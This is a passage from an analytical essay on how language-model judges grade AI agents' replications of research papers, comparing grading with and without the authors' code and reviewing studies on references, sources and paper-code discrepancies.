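The paper-level correlations are much lower than the 0.73 that Seo and colleagues found for reference-free grading. One likely reason is that each column covers a single system, so the judge has to identify the papers on which that system did better, which is harder than telling a strong system from a weak one. Judging whether a particular replication is any good is closer to this harder task.

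However, the test favours the scores that use reference code, because the students also saw that code and their instructions described it as the absolute standard for correctness. Those instructions also resembled the mixed-level prompt, so some of the agreement with the mixed-level score came from that similarity. People who had read only the paper might have agreed more with the paper-level score.

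The sample is also small. With 13 papers, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.1 to 0.8 for a correlation of 0.48, and about 0.5 to 0.9 for a correlation of 0.81. All four columns show the same pattern, but they aren't independent confirmations of it, because they cover the same papers and the same group of students.

### Details that appear only in the code

According to Zhao and colleagues, the agents were good at reproducing the overall design of a model but often departed from the reference code in small settings, such as the stride and padding of a convolution. A convolution slides a small window across an image and computes a value at each position. The stride is how far the window moves each time, and the padding is the number of extra pixels added to each edge. If an image is n pixels wide, the window is k pixels wide, the padding is p and the stride is s, the output width is:

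⌊(n + 2p − k) ÷ s⌋ + 1

The brackets mean rounding down. For an image 32 pixels wide, a 3-pixel window and a padding of 1, the output is 32 pixels wide with a stride of 1 and 16 pixels wide with a stride of 2. The height also halves with a stride of 2, so the layer passes on a quarter as many values, which could change the model's accuracy.

Suppose a paper mentions only "a convolutional layer with a 3 × 3 window", and two replications use different strides. Both match that description, so a judge with only the paper has no reason to object to either. A judge with the authors' code would see which stride they used. The same applies to learning-rate schedules, which Zhao and colleagues found are often missing from papers.

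It's less clear that the judge should deduct points for such a difference. If the paper doesn't specify the stride, either choice is consistent with the paper, though one may not reproduce the results. Zhao and colleagues argue that the code-level scores are too low because the reference code contains settings that the paper never mentions. They think the paper-level scores are too high because code that does broadly the right thing scores well against a general description.

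Mixed-level grading is a sensible compromise because the paper determines what the judge grades and the code shows how to implement it. This doesn't remove the problem entirely. The prompt also tells the judge to consider all details related to a key point, which could include a stride that the paper doesn't state. And if the judge leaves an important component out of its five key points, a submission can omit that component with little effect on its score.

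Each of the three scores costs about $0.50 per submission, with or without the authors' code. Preparing that code as a reference takes the most work, because Zhao and colleagues trimmed and reran every repository by hand.

### How instructions set a judge's leniency

A judge's scores also depend on how its instructions treat missing parts. In *RepLLM*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) use what they call a coverage-first prompt to grade code for computer-networking papers. The judge is given the paper and the code, but no reference. It scores correctness, completeness and maintainability, then gives an overall score out of 10.

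The prompt instructs the judge to focus on how much of the paper the code implements, not on how many faults it can find. A missing component limits the maximum score, but the judge should treat it as "absence of positive evidence" rather than an error. A component that contradicts the paper lowers the score. A matching name or comment doesn't count as an implementation.

The classifier with `consistency = 0.0` would be graded differently under each set of instructions. In the earlier PaperBench illustration, the submission lost a third of its total score for the missing term. In Paper2Code, the omission would be a high-severity fault. Under the coverage-first prompt, the classifier can't get full marks for completeness, but it has made no explicit error. An agent that tried to compute the term and got the sign wrong could lose points for correctness, and might score lower than one that left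 the term out.

The prompt in *AUTOREPRODUCE* assigns 9 to 14 points out of 20 to a key point that the agent has replicated "completely and accurately" but with some non-critical differences. A submission that did this for every key point would score between 45 and 70 out of 100. A mixed-level score of 60 therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the method is wrong or missing.

Jiang and colleagues didn't test other wordings, so their results can't show how much more lenient the coverage-first prompt is. Wording can matter, as Jin and Chen's tests showed, but so can the choice of judge. In the 2026 conference version of *RepLLM*, three models used the same prompt to grade code for seven papers.

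| Code | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one go | 4.04 | 7.26 | 4.89 |
| RepLLM (average of three runs) | 4.31 | 8.16 | 6.06 |
| The authors | 6.44 | 9.31 | 8.96 |

Gemini gave the one-go code a higher score than GPT-5.5 gave the authors' code, although the one-go code failed to run for three of the seven papers. Jiang and colleagues report substantial agreement between the judges' rankings, with a Kendall's W of 0.747 (1 means identical rankings). They conclude that no single judge's bias dominates the average. That supports using the average to compare systems, but a score of 7 means little unless the reader knows which model gave it.

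These results also show that a judge without a reference can distinguish generated code from the authors' code. On average, the three judges scored the authors' code 8.24 and RepLLM's 6.18, a much clearer gap than in Paper2Code. These judges are newer than Paper2Code's, and networking systems may be harder to rebuild than machine-learning models. Jiang and colleagues also did not use a model's quality scores to choose the papers. The near-tie in Paper2Code may therefore have come from its judge, prompt and papers as well as from the missing reference.

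The prompts complicate Paper2Code's main comparison too. The reference-based prompt tells the judge to look for differences from the authors' repository and to give a 5 only to code that matches the repository's quality. The reference-free prompt contains neither instruction. Some of the drop in score from 4.73 to 3.72 may therefore come from the stricter wording rather than from what the judge learned by reading the authors' code.

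Benchmarks could easily improve by publishing the judge's score for the authors' code alongside the agents' scores, as Seo and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues do. Readers could then see how much of the scale the judge uses. GPT-5.5 gives RepLLM's code 67% of the score it gives the authors' code, and DeepSeek gives it 68%, even though their raw scores for RepLLM's code differ by 1.75 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which also wrote RepLLM's code, gives it 88%. It may have favoured its own work, or it may have had too little room at the top of the scale to show the difference.

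## What controlled tests say about giving a judge a reference

Paper2Code changed both the judge's instructions and the material the judge saw, so it's unclear how much of the drop in scores came from reading the authors' code. A controlled test keeps the judge and its instructions the same and changes only the material. Three recent studies have done this with finance questions, news summaries and student code rather than replications. They test the main argument for grounding, which is that a judge can't detect a departure from something it neither sees nor knows.

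### The argument and the reply to it

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a preprint from the company Hosho, put the argument formally. Let y be the output that the judge grades, and w the material that the output had to respect. Whether y is acceptable depends on both, so they write it as a(y, w). Now suppose that the same output would be acceptable under w but not under some other material w′, or the other way round:

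a(y, w) ≠ a(y, w′)

A judge given only y receives the same input in both cases, so apart from random variation between runs, it will give the same verdict, which must be wrong in one of them. A more capable judge has the same problem, because the input lacks the information needed to tell the cases apart.

For example, the invented `bin_reward` function is wrong only because the paper describes rescaling rather than clipping.

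Without a reference, a capable model may still be able to guess how a paper implemented a standard method. Suppose that 90% of the papers in a benchmark rescale their rewards. A judge could fail every submission that clips them and be right for 90% of the papers without reading any. But researchers usually publish a paper because it does something new, and usual practice is a poor guide to the new parts.

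It also matters whether the extra material is a source or a reference. A source is the material the output must be faithful to, such as the article being summarised. A reference is one correct output, such as an expert's summary of that article. In replication, the paper is the source and the authors' repository is a reference. Replication judges normally have the paper already, so evidence that judges need the source doesn't by itself show that they need the repository.

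### Questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether a judge's own knowledge can replace a reference. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full worked answers, taking about an hour on each. The team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark whose reference answers came from GPT-4. The team found that 15 of those answers were wrong or relied on invalid reasoning, and rewrote them.

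Krumdick and colleagues had six models answer all 200 questions and collected three human verdicts on each of the 1,200 answers. An answer with any mistake counted as wrong. They removed the 14% of answers without a clear human verdict and had five of the models grade the rest. Each judge graded under three conditions: with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written answer as the reference. Because the judges had also answered the questions, the team could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong.

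The table shows the kappa between three of the judges and the human graders when the judge marked one answer at a time.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
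| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the judges agreed with the human graders only slightly more than chance would predict on questions the judges had themselves got wrong. With a human reference, GPT-4o's kappa on these questions rose from 0.16 to 0.81, higher than its kappa on the questions it had got right, so the low agreement wasn't simply because the questions were harder to grade.

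A reference answer written by the judge was a poor substitute for one written by a human. SimpleJudge writes its own description of a correct solution, which could fail in the same way if it is based on a wrong reading of the paper.

A good reference can also make up for a weaker model. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, reached a kappa of about 0.55 with human references, whether or not it could answer the question. GPT-4o, using its own answers as references, scored 0.52 on the questions it could answer and 0.13 on the others. These scores cover somewhat different questions, because each model got different ones wrong, but Krumdick and colleagues also conclude that a small judge with human references can beat a larger one without them.

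The reference has to be correct, but it doesn't have to be written by a person. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges had an average kappa of 0.69 when given human references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answers, which people had checked. The margins of error for these two figures overlap. Average kappa was 0.46 without a reference and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question. When the team edited the human references to include a mistake, kappa dropped to 0.21, mainly because the judges marked correct answers as wrong. A judge occasionally identified the mistake and graded against the reference, but most didn't.

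These results probably make human references look somewhat better than they are, because the human graders saw the same references. The judges are also old, and newer models could answer more of the questions. In replication, the equivalent of answering the question is working out how to implement the paper's method, and the low scores on RECLAIM's papers without code suggest that this is still difficult.

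### What the source adds

Kumar and colleagues ran the same judges with and without the source on several public datasets. In one example, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that the passages didn't give enough information. A judge given only this reply reported no problems in any of three runs. When it was also given the passages, it reported that one of them contained a price range per square foot.

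The clearest result comes from a test on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 when they saw only the claim, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When they also saw the document, they scored 0.775 to 0.795.

Unsurprisingly, a judge needs the document to tell whether the document supports a claim. Without it, the choice of model mattered little, and paying for a better judge didn't come close to making up for the missing document. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the three judges were within 0.022 of each other when none had the document. Three models are too few to establish a general limit, and this task leaves less room for background knowledge than the finance questions did.

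Searching the answer for contradictions didn't help either. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge without the source a tool to do this, the share of errors it found fell from 65% to 30%, because most of the wrong answers were internally consistent. A replication can also be internally consistent while implementing the wrong method.

On a set of factual questions, a judge without the source did worse when it saw the question as well as the answer. It wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers, compared with 20% when it saw only the answer. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to form its own answer and grade against that. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain, but it fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that judges did poorly when they used their own answers as references.

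For summaries of long documents, giving the judge the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Kumar and colleagues think the judge couldn't make use of a source that long. This is a concern for replication, where the judge may have to compare a full paper with thousands of lines of code. For translations out of English, seeing the source text made the judge 7 to 11 percentage points worse at finding errors.

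Withholding material from a judge does more damage if a system acts on the judge's feedback. In one experiment, models revised 1,080 responses that initially met 84% of the constraints in their instructions, such as a word limit. After revision with feedback from a judge that saw only the response, the responses met 70%, compared with 87% when the models were told to revise without feedback. Feedback from a judge that had seen the instructions brought the figure to 88%, barely better than no feedback.

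Some of the preprint's results deserve more trust than others. Kumar and colleagues split their predictions into 83 testable parts before running the experiments. They tested 81, of which 32 met the standard they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the numerical predictions from their theory failed. They recorded the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm the dates.

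Many results also depend on a small language model that decided whether a judge's complaint matched an error that people had marked. In one comparison, giving the judge the source raised the share of errors found by 26 points under this method, but lowered it by 3 points under a stricter method that checked for overlapping quotations. The 1,100 claims avoid this problem because they were scored directly against human labels. The large gap between judges with and without the source is therefore more reliable than the theory or the exact size of the smaller effects.

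### A reference beside the source

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a correct reference helps a judge more than the source alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 632 sentences from machine-written news summaries, about half of which contained a factual error, with and without the original article and a human-written summary. In the table, precision is the share of flagged errors that were real.

| Material shown with the summary | Correct sentences wrongly flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
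|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the article raised precision by 0.195. Adding the reference summary removed 0.160 of that gain, or 82%, probably because any summary leaves things out. If the reference omits a true fact, the judge flags a sentence containing that fact as unsupported, even though the article would have confirmed it. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, but they didn't test this.

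On factual questions with a single correct answer, the reference had the opposite effect. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither the source nor the reference answer, 0.852 with the source and 0.919 with the reference. Showing both improved accuracy by about 0.05 over the source alone. Much of the reference's advantage was in recognising correct answers, which is easy when they repeat the reference. The advantage was smaller on false answers, of which the judge caught 88% with the reference and 85% with the source. The test was exploratory, but two repeats gave nearly the same figures.

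Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference helps when there is only one acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. A replication rubric has criteria of both kinds. For example, a learning rate stated in the paper has one right value, but the code that loads the data can be organised in many ways. This suggests showing the judge the authors' code only for criteria with one acceptable answer. The mixed-level score in AUTOREPRODUCE is a partial version of this.

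A repository also differs from a news summary in that it often contains settings that the paper leaves out, whereas a faithful summary contains nothing that isn't in the article. If the goal is to reproduce the published results, the submission has to match those settings, so for them the repository works more like a source. The news-summary test can't show how a judge would handle a reference that is partly a source.

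### How much of the source a judge needs

A benchmark could save money on long prompts if the judge needed only part of the material. Kumar and colleagues tested several ways of showing the judge the source, using 166 answers to questions. They counted how many errors the judge found and how many false complaints, the equivalent of false fails, it made per error-free answer.

| How the judge saw the source | Errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
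|---|---|---|
| In full | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| Only the three sentences nearest each claim | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| In full, with numbered sentences and a required citation | about 92% | 2.88 |

When the judge saw only the nearest sentences, which made up 11% of the source, it still found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. However, it made more false complaints, so this version did not meet the standard Kumar and colleagues had set. When they removed those sentences and showed the judge the other 89%, false complaints nearly tripled.

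Requiring a citation for every complaint cut false complaints by 14% with almost no downside. A replication judge could likewise cite a sentence in the paper and a line in the code for every criterion it marks as failed. The test covered only complaints, so it doesn't show whether citations would also prevent false passes.

Irrelevant material did little harm when the judge also had the right source. Mixing that source with up to ten unrelated documents lowered the judge's recall by 2 to 5 points. Replacing it with a document from another question was much worse. In that test, the judge made 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer with the right source, 12.4 with no source and 20.9 with the wrong one.

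This suggests that for a judge such as SimpleJudge, which selects files before grading, including too many files is less risky than leaving out the relevant one. Finding the right file may also be harder than finding the right sentence, because code may share no words with the paragraph it implements, while a claim usually shares some with its supporting sentence.

Across combinations of the source and the list of requirements, the source accounted for the whole increase in errors found, while the list prevented the most false complaints, about 3.6 per error-free answer. Kumar and colleagues did this analysis after their original prediction failed, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds for replication, a rubric would mainly stop a judge from inventing requirements, and the judge would still need the paper or the authors' code to find errors.

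Asking a judge to restate the source before grading summaries of long documents lowered its accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, although the restatements were mostly faithful. Restating the instructions instead lowered accuracy even more, so the extra writing step may have been the problem. SimpleJudge takes a similar step when it describes a correct solution, and would be worth testing without that step.

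### Student code with and without the solution

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to replication because its judges graded code, in notebooks from two practical exams at a Saudi university. One exam was in computer vision (570 students, marked out of 35) and the other in machine learning (1,038 students, marked out of about 65). Two people had graded each student's work. The standard prompt contained the question, the rubric and a model solution, but the team removed the solution in some runs.

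The table shows how far the judge's total was from the average of the two human marks. The last column shows how far apart those two marks were.

| Judge and exam | Error with solution | Error without solution | Difference between human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash-Lite, computer vision | 3.34 | 4.13 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite, machine learning | 7.53 | 12.46 | 5.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, computer vision (first 100 students) | 1.23 | 1.63 | 3.43 |
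| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, computer vision | 7.49 | 3.12 | 2.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, machine learning | 4.57 | 4.73 | 5.13 |

On the computer vision exam, Flash-Lite marked students an average of 1.8 points too low with the solution and 3.3 points too high without it. Reference-free scores in Paper2Code were also higher, but in the exam comparison the solution was the only difference.

The stronger Gemini model graded well with or without the solution. Removing the solution raised its error by only 0.4 points, with overlapping margins of error, and the error was still less than half the typical gap between the two human graders. This is good evidence that a capable model may not need a solution to grade common exercises, such as adapting a pretrained image classifier. However, the judge still had the rubric. A new method from a research paper would be a harder test because the model's training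 data would contain fewer examples of correct code.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B graded the computer vision exam much better without the reference solution. With it, the model marked students more than 7 points too low on average, and in its explanations it often penalised harmless differences such as variable names. Including the solution made almost no difference on the machine learning exam, so even for one model the value of a reference can depend on the task.

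A model solution also didn't protect judges from badly worded instructions. Habibullah and colleagues kept the solution in the prompt but added a short preamble that told the judge to be harsh and never give partial credit to a task that didn't run correctly. On the computer vision exam, the errors of 14 of 17 open models rose above 8 points, and three of those models gave nearly every student a zero. None of the judges ran the notebooks or saw their saved outputs, so they had to guess from the code whether a task would run.

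### Comparing two programs

Even with the authors' code, a judge has to recognise which differences from it matter. In *MLIRBench*, Maganti, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this for programs in MLIR, a framework for the intermediate code that compilers produce between source code and machine code. They had a language model make altered versions of 40 small programs, then ran each altered version and its original on the same inputs to see whether the outputs matched, differed or could not be produced because of an error.

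One of the altered programs is meant to find the largest number in each row. The original starts from minus infinity and replaces this value whenever it reaches a larger number, while the altered version starts from 0. For a row containing −3, −1 and −2, the original returns −1 and the altered version returns 0. Both return the same result for any row with a positive number.

Nine models predicted the outcome from the two programs without seeing the outputs. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 93% of the 1,768 pairs, but it recognised only 69% of the 275 pairs whose outputs differed, and labelled 84 of them as equivalent. A judge that compares a submission with the authors' code could therefore miss a change that affects the result. Intermediate code is harder to read than Python, which may have lowered the scores. But each altered program was a close copy of the original, so the two were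 far easier to match up than the authors' repository and one that an agent wrote from scratch would be.

*MLIRBench* also uses a judge, GPT-5.4-mini, to grade the models' predicted outputs and explanations. The judge receives both programs, a record of what happened when they ran and, where available, Gemini 2.5 Flash's pre-written explanation of the pair. This generated reference probably adds little information, because Gemini based it on the programs and a list of the edits. The record of the run is more valuable because it contains results that a model might not work out from the code.

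The benchmark's total score is a poor measure of what the generated reference contributes. A third of the total depends on whether the model chose the right outcome, which a program checks without the judge. Another third is for the model's explanation, which the judge scores out of 4. If the reference changed that score by half a point, a considerable change for the explanation, the total would move by only about 4 points out of 100. On a sample of 100 pairs, three repeat gradings stayed within 1.15 points of the original totals, but this shows only that the judge is consistent.

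## When the authors' code is a poor standard

Mistakes in the authors' repository can mislead a judge, as faulty reference answers did in the tests by Krumdick and colleagues. Some papers have no repository, and agents may have memorised existing repositories. A correct submission can also look nothing like the authors' code.

### Missing and incomplete repositories

Many papers have no repository to use as a reference. Seo and colleagues put the code-release rate at 19.5%, but the true rate is probably higher, because they counted a paper as having code only if its abstract linked to GitHub.

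Benchmark designers can also choose papers that have code. Almost all of PaperBench's papers have a repository online. But replication is most useful for papers without code, and a judge that does well with a reference may do worse on those papers.

While building PaperBench, Starace and colleagues observed that many repositories are also incomplete or contain bugs, though they give no count. They don't expect these repositories to get full marks on the benchmark's own rubrics. A judge can still use an incomplete repository for the parts it contains and the paper for the rest, but only if the judge can tell which parts are missing or wrong.

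### Where papers and code disagree

Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SCICOQA*, tested whether models can find places where a paper and its code disagree. They built a dataset of 635 discrepancies, defined as meaningful conflicts between the method in a paper and in its code. They excluded ordinary bugs, settings a user can change without editing the code, and standard engineering steps, such as adding a tiny number to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

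They collected the real cases from two sources:

- **GitHub issues**, which are problems that users report to a repository's owners. A small language model searched 10,636 issues from 1,890 repositories and picked out 232 candidates. The researchers kept 59 of them.
- **Reproducibility reports** by people who had tried to reproduce a published paper. GPT-5 extracted 132 candidates from 171 reports, and the researchers kept 65.

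GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked each case against the paper and the code, and the researchers decided any cases where the two models gave different answers. This left 92 real discrepancies from 72 papers. GPT-5 created the other 543 by changing a few lines of code in the repositories of 204 papers, half of them from outside computer science.

The real discrepancies fall into three types. The last column of the table is an inference about what could happen if a judge treated the code as the standard.

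| Type | Real cases | Example | Risk for a submission that follows the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 51 | The paper averages a score, but the code takes the maximum | The judge reports a mistake |
| Paper omission | 29 | The code normalises values between a network's layers, which the paper never mentions | The judge reports a missing step |
| Code omission | 12 | The paper trains on original and generated images, but the code loads only the generated ones | The judge has nothing to compare the step with |

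About half of the real cases concern the core algorithm or the loss function. The dataset can't show how common discrepancies are, because each real case comes from a paper with a reported problem. Some of the repositories are reimplementations by people other than the paper's authors.

Still, a paper with one reported discrepancy may have several more. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the extra discrepancies that three models reported in 20 of these papers. They confirmed 129 discrepancies, or more than six per paper, including the known cases but not minor ones.

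### How many discrepancies models find

Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave each paper and its code to 22 models and asked them to list the discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). With so few cases, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

Paper omissions were the hardest type to find. Code contains many details that a paper doesn't need to mention, so the model has to decide which ones matter. The two best models each found 59.5% of the cases from GitHub but only 36.0% of the cases from reproducibility reports, half of which were paper omissions. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the synthetic cases, but it had written those cases itself.

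Even the 46.7% may be too high. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped filter the real cases, so the dataset probably lacks some discrepancies that neither model could recognise even when told where to look.

Measured against the 129 confirmed discrepancies, GPT-5 had a precision of 88% and a recall of 51%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had a precision of 95% and a recall of 41%. The discrepancies these leading models report are usually real, but they miss many, so finding none is weak evidence that the paper and code agree.

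These results depend on another judge, GPT-OSS 20B, which decided whether a model's description matched a known discrepancy. The researchers labelled 1,039 descriptions by hand, 143 of them as matches, and the judge's F1 against these labels was 87.5%. A second judge, Qwen3 32B, agreed closely with the first (kappa 0.838), but its F1 against the same labels was only 70.0%. Matching two short descriptions is much easier than grading a repository, so the 87.5% is weak evidence of how well a judge would grade replications.

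Baumgärtner and Gurevych then removed the paper and gave the models only the code. For the eight best models, average recall fell from 39.9% to 20.8% on the real cases and from 52.5% to 36.3% on the synthetic cases. The models could still find some discrepancies because a repository's README often summarises the paper and they may have seen the paper in training. A judge grading a submission therefore needs the paper as well as the authors' code, because with the code alone it would be much less likely to notice that the code was wrong.

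### Opposite verdicts on the same submission

One paper in the dataset presents a method for measuring how confident a language model should be about a question. According to the paper, the method samples several answers and calculates the share that are correct. The authors' code takes the maximum instead, so the result is 1 if any answer is correct.

Suppose that an agent follows the paper. In this simplified version, `correct` is a list with a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one:

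```python
# The submission
def confidence(correct):
    return sum(correct) / len(correct)

# The authors' code
def confidence(correct):
    return max(correct)
```

If three of ten answers are correct, the submission returns 0.3 and the authors' code returns 1. A judge that grades against the paper passes the submission, and one that grades against the code fails it. If the agent had used the maximum, the first judge would fail the submission and the second would pass it.

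The right standard depends on the purpose of the verdict. To measure code faithfulness, the grader should follow the paper and pass the submission. PaperBench's instructions to its judge lead to the same verdict.

If the purpose is to reproduce the published numbers, the code may be the better guide. The authors' code uses the maximum to prepare data for later training, so an agent that uses the average could get different results. Baumgärtner and Gurevych note that authors sometimes simplify a description to make it readable, in which case the code is probably closer to what they ran. But they also note that authors sometimes update their code without updating the paper, so the released code may not be the version that produced the paper's results. If the code changed after the experiments, the paper may be the better record, but often only the authors can say which happened.

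In other cases, the code looks plainly wrong. One paper in the dataset adds a penalty to its loss whenever a quantity ξ is negative, but the code penalises positive values:

Paper: min(ξ, 0)²  
Code: max(ξ, 0)²

For ξ = −2, the paper's penalty is 4 and the code's is 0. For ξ = 3, the paper's penalty is 0 and the code's is 9. A judge that rewarded similarity to this code would reward an agent for repeating an apparent mistake.

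When a paper and its code conflict, *ReproBridge* (2026), a project that makes machine-learning papers easier to reproduce, follows the paper and records where the conflict occurs and which tasks it affects. In one example, the learning rate is 10⁻⁴ in the paper and 10⁻³ in the code. A separate analysis, done with the help of AI agents, found 238 contradictions affecting 669 tasks, but nobody has validated these by hand. It counted a contradiction only if the code differed from an explicit statement in the paper, and it separately recorded details the paper did not specify.

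A replication judge could use similar rules. It would grade against the paper where the paper is explicit, and where the paper leaves out a detail, it could check the authors' code to see what they did. If a submission followed the paper but missed a published number affected by a known conflict between the paper and the code, the benchmark could mark the result as disputed instead of counting it against the agent.

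### Code the agent has already seen

A benchmark can block an agent's access to the authors' repository, but it can't remove the repository from the model's training data. In 2025, Starace and colleagues thought this was unlikely to have affected the models of the time, because PaperBench's papers were so recent, but they expected it to become a problem for later models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's training data, for example, runs to January 2025, after the papers came out.

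Models may do better on papers that were in their training data. Most of the leading models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested did worst on papers from 2025, which were largely too new to be included. The newer papers may also have been harder for other reasons, so the result is only suggestive.

This objection applies to any method of grading, because memorisation can raise an agent's score by letting it submit better code than it could have written from the paper alone. Dropping the reference wouldn't fix this. Reference-based grading adds its own problem, though, because it can reward details that the agent couldn't have learned from the paper. In the confidence example, an agent that took the maximum would contradict the paper but match the repository, and a judge using the repository as its standard would give the agent credit.

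Known discrepancies between a paper and its authors' code could serve as a test for memorisation. If an agent repeatedly contradicted the paper in the same unusual ways as the code, the match would probably not be a coincidence. A match on common choices would be weaker evidence. Many programmers normalise values between a network's layers by habit, for example, so an agent might do the same without having seen the repository.

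### Correct code that looks different

A judge comparing two repositories has to match their corresponding parts. If it matches functions by name or location, it may mark correct code as wrong because the agent organised it differently.

*Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) presents a system for comparing bioinformatics papers with their code. The system wrongly labelled one paper and its code as inconsistent. That paper's results were calculated from a confusion matrix, a table of correct and incorrect predictions for each category. The code did include this calculation, but the system missed it because it extracted only functions and the calculation was part of a longer script. The system also made the opposite mistake, matching vague descriptions in papers with code that merely resembled them.

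The same could happen with PaperBench's binning criterion. The authors might rescale a reward, multiply it by 32 and round down, while an agent rescales it and looks up the result in a list of 32 equal intervals. Both put a reward of 0.7 in bin 27, but they share few lines of code. A judge could fail the second version because it contains no multiplication by 32.

Stronger models seem less prone to this kind of error. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked reported discrepancies by hand, 34 of GPT-OSS 20B's 103 reports were wrong, and 20 of those errors came from misreading the code. In some cases, the model failed to recognise a variable that had different names in the paper and the code. GPT-5 was wrong in 10 of 70 reports, and misread the code in only one. This fits the exam results from Habibullah and colleagues, in which a model solution led Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to penalise harmless differences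 but did not worsen the stronger Gemini model's grading.

Developers can also filter out trivial differences. In *Dude*, one agent picks out notable pieces of code, and a second keeps only those highly relevant to the paper before checking for a conflict. This should reduce false fails, but a filter based on the paper's content might also discard an important step that the paper never mentions.

### Criteria with one answer and criteria with many

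Judges make errors when correct code looks unfamiliar. Like the results from Kumar and colleagues, these errors are a reason to choose a reference for each criterion instead of one for the whole submission. The studies described here haven't tested this inference on replications.

| Criterion | Acceptable answers | Suitable reference |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate stated in the paper | One value | The paper |
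| Setting that the paper leaves out but the results depend on | Usually one value | The authors' code or a note from the authors |
| Reported accuracy | One number, within a tolerance | The paper's number and a stated tolerance |
| Confidence calculated as an average | One formula, written in many ways | The formula and an example with its correct output |
| Data loader | Many | A description of the data it must deliver |
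| Division of the code into modules | Many | None in most cases |

The authors' code is most useful in the second row, where it contains information the paper lacks. For a data loader, a safer standard would be a description of the correct output, such as 50,000 training images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

The confidence example shows why the distinction should apply to what the code does, not how it is written. An agent could correctly calculate the average with a loop, a library function or a running total, but calculating the maximum would be wrong however the agent wrote it. A criterion that mixes what the code does with how it is written, such as "the confidence function matches the authors' implementation", should be split or reworded.

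Researchers could test this idea by having experts label each criterion as having one answer or many, then running the same judge with and without the authors' code. If the idea is right, the code should improve the judge's agreement with experts mainly on the one-answer criteria, and should help little or reduce agreement on the others.

### Repairing the reference

Benchmark designers could check each repository against its paper before any judge uses it. They would need to do this only once per paper, and a model could do the first pass. People would still need to confirm the discrepancies it found and look for others. In the check of 20 papers, GPT-5 missed 63 of the 129 confirmed discrepancies, or about three per paper.

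The authors can settle conflicts that nobody else can, and PaperBench's addenda already record their clarifications. But their help is hard to get and takes a lot of time. Starace and colleagues approached 42 authors to recruit 20, and each rubric took several weeks to complete.

A rubric can also name acceptable variants. For the confidence example, it might read, "Confidence is the share of sampled answers that are correct. Any method of calculating this share is acceptable, but taking the maximum is not." The judge could then grade the criterion without seeing the authors' code. No one can list every valid variant in advance, so the rubric should describe the required behaviour and give variants only as examples.

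Another option is to show the judge several references. Some papers have independent reimplementations, and seeing two data loaders with different structures would indicate to the judge that neither structure is required. If both repositories used the same formula, that would be some evidence that it was right, unless one had copied the other. However, extra references make the prompt longer and add more code to check for mistakes.

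The judge's prompt could instead include only the part of the authors' code that concerns the criterion. Baumgärtner and Gurevych found that GPT-5 detected 77.5% of discrepancies when all the relevant code came within the first 32,000 tokens of the prompt, but only 50.7% when some of it came after 131,000. Prompt length may not explain the whole difference, because larger repositories may be harder to understand. A short excerpt would also give the judge fewer irrelevant differences to object to.

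The excerpt has to include enough context. In the confidence example, the authors' code also calculates the average, but the later steps never use it. A judge given only the line that calculates the average would mark the code as following the paper.

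## Making a verdict checkable

Even with the right excerpt from the right reference, a judge can misread the submission or invent a line of code. Someone else can find the mistake only if the verdict includes the lines the judge relied on, the result of running them, and an explanation of how the judge's observations led to the score.

### A procedure for grading one criterion

The procedure below combines steps that separate projects have used or that their results suggest. None of those projects has tested it as a whole.

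1. A program lists every file and function in the submission, and the judge searches all of them for code that bears on the criterion.
2. The judge receives the matching passage of the paper. If the paper leaves out a detail that affects the results, the judge also receives the matching excerpt from the authors' code.
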